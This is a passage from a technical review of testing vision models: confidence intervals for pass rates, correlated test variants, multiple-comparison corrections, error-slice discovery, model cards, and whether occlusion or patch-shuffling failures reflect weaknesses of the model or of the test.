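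This formula works badly on small slices. If a model passes 20 tests out of 20, the standard error is zero, as though failure were impossible. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found several alternatives more accurate, among them the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is roughly the pass rate the tester would get after adding two passes and two failures to the data. For 20 passes out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 810 passes out of 1,000, it runs from 78.5% to 83.3%, almost the same as the interval from the normal approximation.

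The drop from 90% to 81% also has a margin of error, which is 2.1 points. The model was tested on the same 1,000 images both times, and its score changed on only 120 of them, so the standard error of the difference is √(120 − 90²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0106. Treating the two figures as separate samples would give a wider margin of 3.1 points. Miller recommends pairing results this way whenever two models answer the same questions, and it works equally well for one model before and after a change.

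These intervals account only for chance in which images were sampled. A model with 83% accuracy on a test set of 50,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, yet accuracy fell by far more than that on Recht and colleagues' new images.

### Ten variants are not ten images

A program can make ten rotated variants of each photograph, which turns 1,000 images into 10,000 tests. Putting n = 10,000 into the formula would give a margin of 0.8 points. That margin is too small, because a model that fails on one rotated cougar is likely to fail on the same cougar rotated differently.

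Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of one image, and B the number of variants. The variance of the number of passes per image is the sum of B variances, each p(1 − p), and B(B − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Together they come to Bp(1 − p)[1 + (B − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses it to convert correlated outcomes into an effective number of independent ones:

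effective number of tests = total number of tests / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

With ten variants and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,800 independent tests. The margin is then 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for a single variant of each image. Even unlimited variants would be equivalent to only 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 independent tests.

The true value of ρ varies a lot. MGSM, a mathematics test, poses each of 250 questions in ten languages. Miller reports a standard error of 1.62 points when related questions are treated as a group and 0.86 when they are not, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, with an average correlation of 0.896. Its full set of questions therefore provides only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting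 for the correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, so three leading models that scored within a point of one another can no longer be told apart.

If every image has the same number of variants, the tester doesn't need to estimate ρ. They can average the outcomes for each image and apply the ordinary standard error formula to those 1,000 averages.

### Thirty checks

A checklist usually contains many comparisons, such as one for each slice or operator. A check at the 5% level raises an alarm when chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time. If a tester runs 30 such checks on a model with no real weaknesses, an average of 1.5 (30 × 0.05) will raise false alarms. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

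The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of checks, so each of the 30 checks is tested at 0.05/30 ≈ 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many real problems. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last p-value, in position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/30, and reports the first k results. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results.

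Another safeguard is to repeat each promising check on fresh data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested this on a language model's errors in *Measurement Under Selection*. They shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern was due to chance. On a benchmark with 41 candidate patterns, Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% limit reported at least one pattern in 4.6% of the shuffles. When the pattern also had to reappear in held-out questions, with a difference of at least ten points, the rate fell to 1.4%.

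Real weaknesses go unnoticed in small samples. In simulations with 55 to 80 questions in each half of the data, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A checklist that shows no weak slices may therefore just have had too few images in each slice to detect them.

### Finding slices that nobody has named

Most image collections have no record of weather, lighting or background, so a tester can't compute a pass rate for "stop signs in snow". Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar errors and name them afterwards. The usual point of comparison is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which works in three steps.

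1. **Embed.** A separate model, CLIP, turns each image into a vector called an embedding. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to place a picture close to text that describes it, so pictures with similar content lie near one another.
2. **Cluster.** Domino assumes that the images come from several groups, each with a typical embedding, true label and prediction. It chooses the groups to maximise Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ, where Sⱼ is group j and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for image i. A higher γ gives more weight to sharing the same kind of error, and a lower one to looking alike.
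3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches what is left.

Suppose a bird detector has learned to rely on sky. Pictures of empty sky share the true label "no bird", the prediction "bird" and similar embeddings, so they should form a cluster. Subtracting the average "no bird" picture leaves mainly the sky, and the best description of the cluster might be "a photo of the sky".

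A cluster is only a candidate weakness. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, defines a bug as a group t, united by an understandable concept, for which P(fail | t) ≫ P(fail), meaning a slice whose failure rate is far above the base rate. The probability applies to all images that fit the description, so a tester should check it on new ones. The threshold is a matter of choice. Eyuboglu and colleagues require accuracy to be 10 points lower inside the slice than outside it. In the rotation example, where the base failure rate is 19%, a slice failing at 22% would not count as a bug, but one failing at 50% would.

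Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had constructed with a known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. Domino is therefore more likely than not to miss an unknown weakness in a user's model.

Newer methods do better on such tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for images that have high error and are close neighbours in the embedding space. It is evaluated by precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the true weak slice. Depending on the cause of the weakness, the method scores 47 to 61% and Domino 36 to 53%.

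This measure can make a slice look better than it is, because it ignores the rest of the slice. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds. About 53% of the ten most typical images were from the right group, but only 5% of the whole slice was. Someone looking at the top ten would have got a fair idea of the problem, but a failure rate computed over the whole slice would have meant very little. Konforti and colleagues' own method reaches 83% and 76% at best, but it needs a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then derives the label from them, so it can't be used on a commercial model that returns only labels.

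*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the order by describing the images before looking for groups of failures. A multimodal language model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and tags every image with them. The program then searches combinations of tags and keeps those on which the tested model has low accuracy. Each combination defines a group of images, or slice, so every slice has a readable description from the start. The method found about 500 error slices for CLIP, but it accepts slices with as few as ten images. With a base failure rate of 19%, about 27 of every 1,000 ten-image slices would show five or more failures by chance, even if the model had no particular weakness on them. A long list of small slices therefore needs checking on new images.

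The most thorough recent trial on real data is *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied a simplified Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another set of 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80 to 94% across groups based on recorded features such as age, sex and type of view. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from the remaining images.

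The group with 61% accuracy shows why a low figure needs a closer look. The model labelled nearly everyone in it ill, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy was 61% because about 61% of the group were ill. Bissoto and colleagues could find nothing that set these images apart except the model's tendency to label them ill. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it can group images that share no visible feature. The second-worst group was more informative because many of its patients had pacemakers.

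*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that networks learn to ignore irrelevant differences in how an image was taken, so images that fail because of those differences may not cluster together in the embedding space. Bissoto and colleagues' clusters did separate front from side views, which look very different, but clustering could still miss subtler effects, such as a change in scanner settings.

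The names given to slices are also less reliable than they look. In Konforti and colleagues' tests, Domino described a slice of misclassified female faces as "man". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different users drew different conclusions from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on other images of that kind. Gao and colleagues found the same when they collected new images to match Domino's captions. Failure rates on those images were close to the base rate and well below those for slices found by people.

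### From results table to model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a document that accompanies a model and sets out its intended use and measured performance. Du and colleagues suggest adding checklist results to the evaluation part of the card, together with the hypothesis behind each test. The rotation example might appear like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
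| Hypothesis | People still recognise the object after rotation of a random half of the patches |
| Settings | 16-pixel patches, turned by 90°, 180° or 270° |
| Images | 1,000 validation images, one variant of each |
| Accuracy before rotation | 90.0% |
| Pass rate | 81.0% (95% interval 78.5 to 83.3%) |
| Pass rate over images first right | 88.3% |
| Checks in the whole run | 30, with Bonferroni correction |

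A designer would use the card to decide what to fix. The last pass rate shows that the model loses about one in nine of its right answers when images are rotated, and comparing it with the same row for other operators shows whether to fix rotation first. Weak slices suggest what data to collect or how to retrain. Bissoto and colleagues retrained their model to do better on the group with many pacemakers, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They measured this on only 200 labelled cases, which is probably too few to be confident of such a small gain.

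A regulator is more likely to ask whether the model meets a requirement. If the requirement is an 80% pass rate, the card doesn't establish that the model meets it, because the interval extends down to 78.5%. With an observed rate of 81%, the manufacturer would need about 5,900 independent images to raise the lower end to 80%. If ρ is 0.5, making more variants of the same 1,000 images would not be enough, because any number of variants is equivalent to at most 2,000 independent images.

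The regulator can also see which groups the manufacturer left out. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 19% reported results by age group and fewer than 4% gave information on race or ethnicity. People can act on a reported weakness before anyone fixes the model. One group that Bissoto and colleagues discovered was mostly men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. They propose sending such patients to a specialist, and link this to the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight and monitoring after sale.

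Du and colleagues hope that one card can give designers, deployers and regulators a common language for setting acceptable error rates. They acknowledge that the card does not settle who is responsible when an approved system harms someone, especially if the organisation using the model neither built nor tested it.

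## Do failures on hidden patches show a weakness of the model or of the test?

Du and colleagues ran Vision Checklist on a vision transformer (ViT) and on ResNet-50, and both models failed most often when black squares covered part of the image. Such a failure may mean that the model needed the hidden part of the image, or that the squares themselves distorted its output. Experiments since 2021 suggest that both happen, and that the proportion of each depends heavily on the model's training.

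### Vision Checklist's results

For ordinary photographs, Du and colleagues used TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three collections of small images. Occlusion lowered the pass rate much more than rotation or blur, and changes to the centre of the image had more effect than the other patch changes. The transformer was more robust than ResNet-50 as the share of altered patches rose.

The results appear only as charts, without numbers or margins of error, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. Du and colleagues also assume that an image keeps its label after occlusion, and they report no check of this with people. Some of the failures may therefore be on images that nobody could recognise.

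The ranking of the operators may partly reflect the size of the photographs. A patch of an enlarged CIFAR image holds only a few original pixels, so rotating or blurring it changes very little, but blacking it out removes everything in it. Occlusion would then rank as the most harmful operator for almost any model.

On Waterbirds, average accuracy was high but worst-group accuracy was low, and Du and colleagues' heat map for a photograph of a common yellowthroat shows the transformer relying heavily on the background. The transformer also did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A (hard natural photographs), ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted ones) and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions). These sets have no blacked-out patches, so such patches cannot explain its lead there. Differences in training still could, because Du and colleagues do not say they trained the two models the same way.

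The medical tests used Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays. Both models were very sensitive to having the centre of the image covered, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that the centre determines the label. For Camelyon17 this may be true by definition. In a widely used version of the dataset, the label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a 96 by 96 image contain tumour tissue. If Du and colleagues used that version, covering the centre hides the only part that the label describes, and a pathologist would fail the test too.

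### PatchDrop

Naseer and colleagues used a method they call PatchDrop, which hides patches of an image, to compare ResNet-50 with several vision transformers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One of the transformers, DeiT-S, was trained on ImageNet alone and is about the same size as ResNet-50 (22 million parameters to 23 million). When a random half of the patches were blacked out, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with only a tenth of each image visible.

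The transformers also did better when Naseer and colleagues hid mainly foreground (salient) or mainly background (non-salient) patches. DeiT-B, which scores 81.7% on intact images, scored 75.5% with a random half of the patches hidden. With half of the foreground information or half of the background information hidden, it scored 68.1% in one case and 71.3% in the other. The same share of information can take up very different areas of an image, so these two figures don't show that foreground and background matter about equally.

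The black squares coincided with the transformer's input units, which could explain its lead. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the grid so that the squares no longer lined up, and in another test blacked out single pixels. The transformers kept their lead both times. The lead shrank considerably when the squares were very large, in a 4 by 4 grid, probably because such squares often hide the whole object.

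ResNet-50's accuracy of 0.1% is suspiciously low. The validation set has 50 images of each of 1,000 classes, so a model that answered "maze" every time would score exactly 0.1%. A model that had only lost information would probably score higher with half of each photograph still visible.

Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 image, which loses some detail but hides no part of the scene. DeiT-S still averaged 62.9%, while ResNet-50 averaged 5.4%. Naseer and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's ability to attend to wherever the information is. ResNet-50 can therefore fail when two-thirds of the input is black, even if nothing in the picture is covered. Some of the loss may come from the smaller objects and lower resolution.

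### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out half of the patches in images at random and found that ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, and the network was reacting to the mask instead of the visible half of the photograph. They call this error missingness bias.

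They then hid patches in three orders: at random, most important first and least important first. ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers even when the least important patches were hidden first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were largely unrelated to the old ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. If the only problem were that a dog's legs were hidden, one would expect the model to guess another animal more often than a crossword.

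Patches can be removed from a transformer's input without putting anything in their place. The program cuts up the image and adds the position vectors as usual, then deletes the vectors, or tokens, of the unwanted patches. The attention layers accept a list of any length, so they can process the remaining tokens, which still carry their original positions. Jain and colleagues call this dropping tokens. Their transformer, ViT-S, continued to spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes when tokens were dropped. Its prediction often stayed the same with large parts of the image gone, and when it did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

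This comparison gives black squares only to ResNet-50, so it can't show by itself that transformers tolerate them better. Jain and colleagues also gave both models the same blacked-out images. The transformer was again much less affected than ResNet-50, although dropping tokens affected it even less. Both models were trained on images altered only by cropping and mirroring, so heavier augmentation (altering training images to make a model more robust) can't explain the difference, though other parts of their training differed.

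When Jain and colleagues retrained the models with half of the patches removed, ResNet-50 kept its original predictions with many more patches missing, and much of its gap to the transformer closed. The retrained transformer behaved almost as before. Half a photograph therefore contains enough information for a convolutional network to classify many of the images, and the ordinary ResNet-50 fails largely because it has never learned to ignore black squares.

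Whether these failures show a weakness of the model depends on what the tester wants to know. A faulty camera sensor may produce black blocks, and a test of how ResNet-50 handles such faults should find these failures. If the tester wants to know whether a car's vision system can recognise a half-hidden cyclist, the same failures are weak evidence, because real cyclists are hidden by objects such as vans and hedges rather than by black blocks.

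### Measuring the bias without labels

Missingness bias is often measured by comparing how frequently the model gives each answer before and after masking. Let p_c be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked images. The measure is

bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c),

which is zero if the frequencies stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model calls half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", and after masking calls 10% "tumour" and 90% "healthy". With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

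A tester can calculate this for a commercial model on unlabelled images, but it measures only a systematic bias towards certain answers. If masking makes the model label half of the tumour scans as healthy and half of the healthy scans as tumours, the result is zero even though half of the answers have changed. Testers should therefore use it alongside the pass rate.

Transformers have this bias too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a vision transformer favoured predicting "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. This happened even when they left the central patches uncovered, where the tumour was most likely to be, so hidden tumours are unlikely to explain the result. They also used the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, so the same bias may have contributed to Du and colleagues'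 results on X-rays.

In a task with two answers, this kind of bias towards one answer can make the pass rate misleading, as it did for the group of X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues' model labelled almost entirely ill. The tester should therefore report results for healthy and ill cases separately.

Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple correction removes much of the bias. They replace z, the list of scores that the model gives to the classes, with Wz + b, and choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the answers on masked images match the model's answers on the intact ones. In their tests this often did better than retraining the whole model or changing the transformer to ignore masked patches. The correction uses only the output scores, so those scores must still contain useful information about the image. A tester also needs access to the scores, and the number of values to fit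 grows with the square of the number of classes, reaching about a million for ImageNet.

### Design or training?

Du and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 learns convolutional features that are vulnerable to changes in patches. Naseer and colleagues' figures seem to support this, but DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in training as well as design. DeiT's training uses heavy augmentation, including random erasing, which covers part of a training image, and CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another image. DeiT-S was therefore trained on many images with parts missing.

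Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 with and without such augmentation, on 100 ImageNet classes. They also tried masked image modelling, in which a model first learns to reconstruct hidden patches and then to classify. Both methods made both models much more robust to occlusion, and masked image modelling helped more, but the transformer remained more robust. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) matched the training even more closely, giving ResNet-50 exactly the same settings as the transformer DeiT-S. The transformer was more robust to patches with natural corruptions, but much more vulnerable to patches optimised to fool it.

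The gap narrows further with newer convolutional networks. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) repeated PatchDrop on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modernised design and training, and Swin, a transformer of similar size, training and accuracy. Older convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, lost half their accuracy with about 10% of patches hidden and nearly all of it with about 40% hidden. ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy even at 50%. Swin was slightly ahead of ConvNeXt up to that point and clearly ahead beyond it. ResNet-50's steep loss of accuracy is therefore not common to all convolutional networks.

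Black squares are a crude stand-in for the objects that block a view. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) tested the same two designs with more realistic obstructions. The table gives percentage accuracy for the "tiny" (T) and "small" (S) versions. The first two rows show how often the model's first guess was right, and the last two show how often the right answer was among its top five guesses.

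| Test images | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, nothing hidden | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| The same photographs with cut-out objects pasted over 10 to 30% | 47.6 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Simulated scenes with an object in front | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Real photographs with a block or card in front | 40.4 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |

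Swin leads by 9 to 11 points on the pasted objects, but ConvNeXt leads in the simulated scenes. On the real photographs, Swin leads at one size and ConvNeXt at the other. That set has only about 40 objects, with twelve occluded photographs of each, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues call the transformer's advantage "incontrovertible", which is too strong for the results in the last two rows.

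The comparison on the simulated scenes also depends on the measure. Ruiz and colleagues, who created the scenes, calculated the pass rate only over objects the model recognised when nothing blocked them, and Swin did slightly better than ConvNeXt. Lee and colleagues reported plain accuracy, which also reflects ConvNeXt's greater ability to recognise unobstructed simulated objects.

In another test, Lee and colleagues replaced patches with patches from other photographs. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, and the gap widened as they replaced more. After they retrained ConvNeXt on images mixed in this way, it matched the Swin that had not been retrained, and the tiny version's accuracy on intact images stayed at 82.1%. Swin gained little from the same training. Attention seems to give transformers some ability to ignore irrelevant patches, which a convolutional network can learn from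 mixed images.

Recent studies mostly compare training methods on the same architecture. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compared two models with the same architecture and input size, and one was more robust to occlusion, mainly because of stronger augmentation and better data. The training method in *CODI* improved a transformer's results when the tester hid random patches, especially at high levels of occlusion, and also when the tester hid the patches that received the most attention.

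The benefit of training with masks varies a lot. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares versions of CLIP trained with and without masking. When more than 20% of the image was hidden, the version trained with masking was better by only about 0.7%. When more than 80% was hidden, a new model that also learned to reconstruct images was over 6.2 times as accurate as ordinary CLIP. CLIP's accuracy at that level may have been close to zero, in which case even a small improvement would produce a large ratio.

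Masked training doesn't guarantee robustness to real obstructions either. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well image encoders capture an object's pose, groups real photographs by how much of the object is visible. As the visible share fell below a quarter, BEiT was among the models that lost the most, even though it learned by reconstructing hidden patches. Apart from DeiT III, DINOv2 lost the least. DeiT III hardly declined, but only because its score was poor at every level of visibility, between 0.53 and 0.57, so judging by the size of the drop alone would make it look the most robust.

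Vision Checklist's comparison of ViT and ResNet-50 therefore applies only to the two trained models it tested. Transformers probably have some advantage under heavy occlusion, but it is much smaller than the difference between 70% and 0.1%. A buyer would learn more from testing the models on offer than from knowing which design they use.

### Does a drop show that the model looks in the right place?

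Du and colleagues also conclude from occlusion that the model must have focused on the region that gives the image its meaning, since covering the centre caused a significant drop in the pass rate. A drop alone can't establish this, because missingness bias can lower the pass rate wherever the squares are.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of intact images, 40% with the border blacked out and 30% with an equally large area in the centre blacked out. Covering the centre lowers accuracy by 50 points and covering the border lowers it by 40, so only 10 points can be attributed to the position of the black squares. If the tester drops tokens instead and accuracy is 75% without the border and 50% without the centre, the difference due to position is 25 points. The black squares had therefore hidden much of the centre's importance. Missingness bias can make a model look either more or less sensible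 than it is.

Even a clean result for the centre would show only where the useful information lies. The centre may contain the object, or something that often appears with it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, tested this directly by comparing the inside of each object's bounding box with the outside. They removed one token at a time and recorded the fall in the model's confidence in the correct label,

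Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ,

where ŷ is the confidence with all 196 tokens and ŷ₋ₖ the confidence without token k. They then divided the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object.

Kang and colleagues applied this to three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which learned to reconstruct missing patches. So the models usually relied most on the object, but to very different degrees. For ping-pong balls, the averages were 3.35, 4.83 and 3.18. The ball may fill only one patch, and the models seem to use its surroundings instead.

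In a photograph of a table-tennis match, the player may well be in the middle. If a tester covers the player and the model no longer answers "ping-pong ball", Du and colleagues' reasoning would imply that the model's attention is sensible, when the result is closer to evidence of the opposite. More worryingly, Kang and colleagues found that for some breast X-rays, their models gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue on the chest.

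The method is limited because some of ImageNet's bounding boxes are wrong or cover only part of the object. Removing single tokens can also miss a cue that several patches share, because the model can still find it in the others.

### Controls for an occlusion test

The experiments above suggest several controls. Most of them need only more runs of the model.

| Control | What the tester does | What it helps to separate |
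|---|---|---|
| Several fills | Repeats the test with black, the average colour, random colours and patches from other photographs | A reaction to one filling from the loss of what it covers |
| Equal areas | Hides the same number of patches in the centre, at the border and at random | The importance of a region from the amount hidden |
| Masked training | Runs the test on a version of the model trained on masked images | Missing information from unfamiliar input |
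| Dropped tokens | Deletes the patches from a transformer's input | The effect of removal from the effect of the filling |
| Answer counts | Compares how often the model gives each label before and after | General confusion from a lean towards a few labels |
| Human labels | Shows people a sample of the masked images | Failures of the model from impossible tests |

If the pass rate changes with the fill colour, the colour is part of the problem, but the test may be biased even if the pass rate stays the same. Jain and colleagues found that filling patches with the average colour or random colours affected ResNet-50 in much the same way as black, perhaps because they all leave sharp artificial edges. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but it doesn't fully hide them, since people could still roughly make out the subject of a completely blurred image.

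Jain and colleagues compared fills image by image using LIME, a tool that hides parts of an image to find the important ones. They tried eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME picked out with one colour agreed with those for another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Du and colleagues use LIME for some of their visual explanations, so those explanations also depend on the fill.

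The shape of the hidden region matters as well as its area. A solid central block can hide a whole object, and it has fewer edges than the same number of scattered squares. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares than with small ones. The tester can control for these differences by moving a block of fixed size and shape around the image. Recording how much of the object the block covers each time would also separate the effect of hiding the object from the effect of hiding the centre.

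Training with masks takes more resources than the other controls, and its result needs careful interpretation because retraining produces a different model. If the retrained model passes where the original failed, the visible patches contained enough information and the original failed to use it. This doesn't show whether the original, which still fails on black squares, would also fail when a real object blocks the view. To find out, the tester has to photograph real obstructions, as Lee and colleagues did with painted blocks and pieces of cardboard.

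## Should a model still recognise an image whose patches are rotated or shuffled?

Rotating or shuffling patches keeps all the pixels of a photograph but changes their arrangement. Researchers disagree about whether a model should still label such an image correctly. Du and colleagues pass a model if it gives the original label, because they assume that a photograph keeps its meaning when a random half of its patches are rotated. Qin and colleagues hold that these changes often leave a picture that people can't recognise. On this view, a model that still labels the picture correctly must be using cues that people don't, so a high pass rate is a bad sign.

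Du and colleagues report that the vision transformer withstood altered patches better than ResNet-50, and they cite Qin and colleagues as having similar results. The measurements agree, but Qin and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from them. Du and colleagues are also somewhat inconsistent. Their introduction presents random rotation as a way to find out whether a model has learned "non-robust features" from images whose meaning has been corrupted, which would make a high pass rate the worrying outcome. They also write that shuffling breaks the meaning of an image, in which case there is no reason to expect the model to give the original label.

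The choice between these two readings can reverse the verdict on a model. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 to imitate a network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so captures mostly outlines. When they shuffled image patches on finer and finer grids, its accuracy fell more steeply than that of an ordinary ResNet-34. They took the steeper fall as evidence that the network had learned to use shape, whereas Vision Checklist would have counted it against the network.

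### Qin and colleagues' three alterations

Qin and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in three ways. The first shuffles all the patches, and the second rotates each patch by a random multiple of 90°. The third, which they call infill, covers the centre of the image with patches from its border, which usually removes much of the object. Their rotation is harsher than Du and colleagues' version because it changes about three-quarters of the patches, while Du and colleagues rotate a random half and leave at least half of the image unchanged.

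ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer, labelled 84.1% of the intact images correctly, with 1,000 possible labels. When Qin and colleagues cut each 384-pixel image into 32-by-32-pixel pieces and shuffled all 144, it still labelled 57.8% correctly. In some of their examples, the model was highly confident about a picture that looks like a jumble of pieces.

They did not test people, though. They judged the images "unrecognisable" by looking at examples themselves, and where they compare the model with humans, they use the 0.1% expected from random guessing as the human score. That is almost certainly too low, since parts of a zebra are still easy to recognise after the image is shuffled.

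### Why transformers tolerate shuffling

Naseer and colleagues also found that transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks when patches were shuffled, and they counted this as a strength. This is partly because a transformer gets information about where each patch belongs only from the position vectors. A transformer they trained without position vectors still classified intact images reasonably well and tolerated shuffling even better.

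If the shuffled pieces are the model's own input patches, a transformer without position vectors must give the same answer for any order, because it receives the same set of inputs. It would get a perfect score on a shuffle test, with 100% of its predictions unchanged, even though it could not tell a photograph of a face from the same photograph with its patches rearranged.

Accuracy also depends on whether the shuffled pieces line up with the model's patches. Naseer and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the pieces matched the 196 patches the model had been trained on, because shuffling then leaves the contents of each patch intact. Qin and colleagues tried pieces of 24 pixels, which don't line up with ViT-B/16's 16-pixel patches, and accuracy dropped to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%. Smaller pieces also break up the picture more (there are 256 instead of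 144), so misalignment probably accounts for only part of the drop.

Some newer transformers handle long inputs by replacing full attention with approximations that depend on the order in which the patches enter the model. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) improved ImageNet accuracy by up to 3.01% just by choosing a better patch order. If a tester shuffles the image for such a model, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the new patch order rather than the lost shape of the object.

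Shuffling inside a model is even harder to interpret. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, performs only slightly worse when its image tokens reach the language component in random order. An image encoder has already processed the patches in their original positions, so each token may carry information about its position and surroundings.

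### A model trained only on shuffled images

To test how useful the surviving cues are, Qin and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 entirely on shuffled images with their original labels, keeping every other setting the same. On normal photographs from ImageNet, it reached 79.1% accuracy, only about 5 points below the ordinary model. On ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions, it scored 17 points below the ordinary model, a loss of close to half of that model's accuracy.

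Local cues such as fur and colour are thus nearly enough to classify ImageNet images, but other images may lack them, as a pencil drawing of a dog does. Qin and colleagues call these cues useful but non-robust. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) also found that models rely on local cues, using new images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. When their answer matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while VGG-16, a convolutional network of the period, chose it 17.2% of the time. Transformers that Qin and colleagues trained only on altered images chose the texture 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary transformer.

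The experiment shows what a model can do with little besides local cues, but not how far an ordinary transformer depends on them, since an ordinary transformer can also learn from whole shapes. For some tasks, local detail is the right thing to use. The network in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* identified the source of shuffled images from traces left by the generator, which do not depend on global shape.

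### Training a model to be unsure

Qin and colleagues' remedy is negative augmentation. Ordinary augmentation alters a training image and keeps its label, which teaches the model to ignore the change. Negative augmentation destroys the image and teaches the model not to recognise it. For each training image x, the program makes an altered copy x̃ and adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_ce(x, y) + λ · L_neg(x̃), with L_neg(x̃) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x̃).

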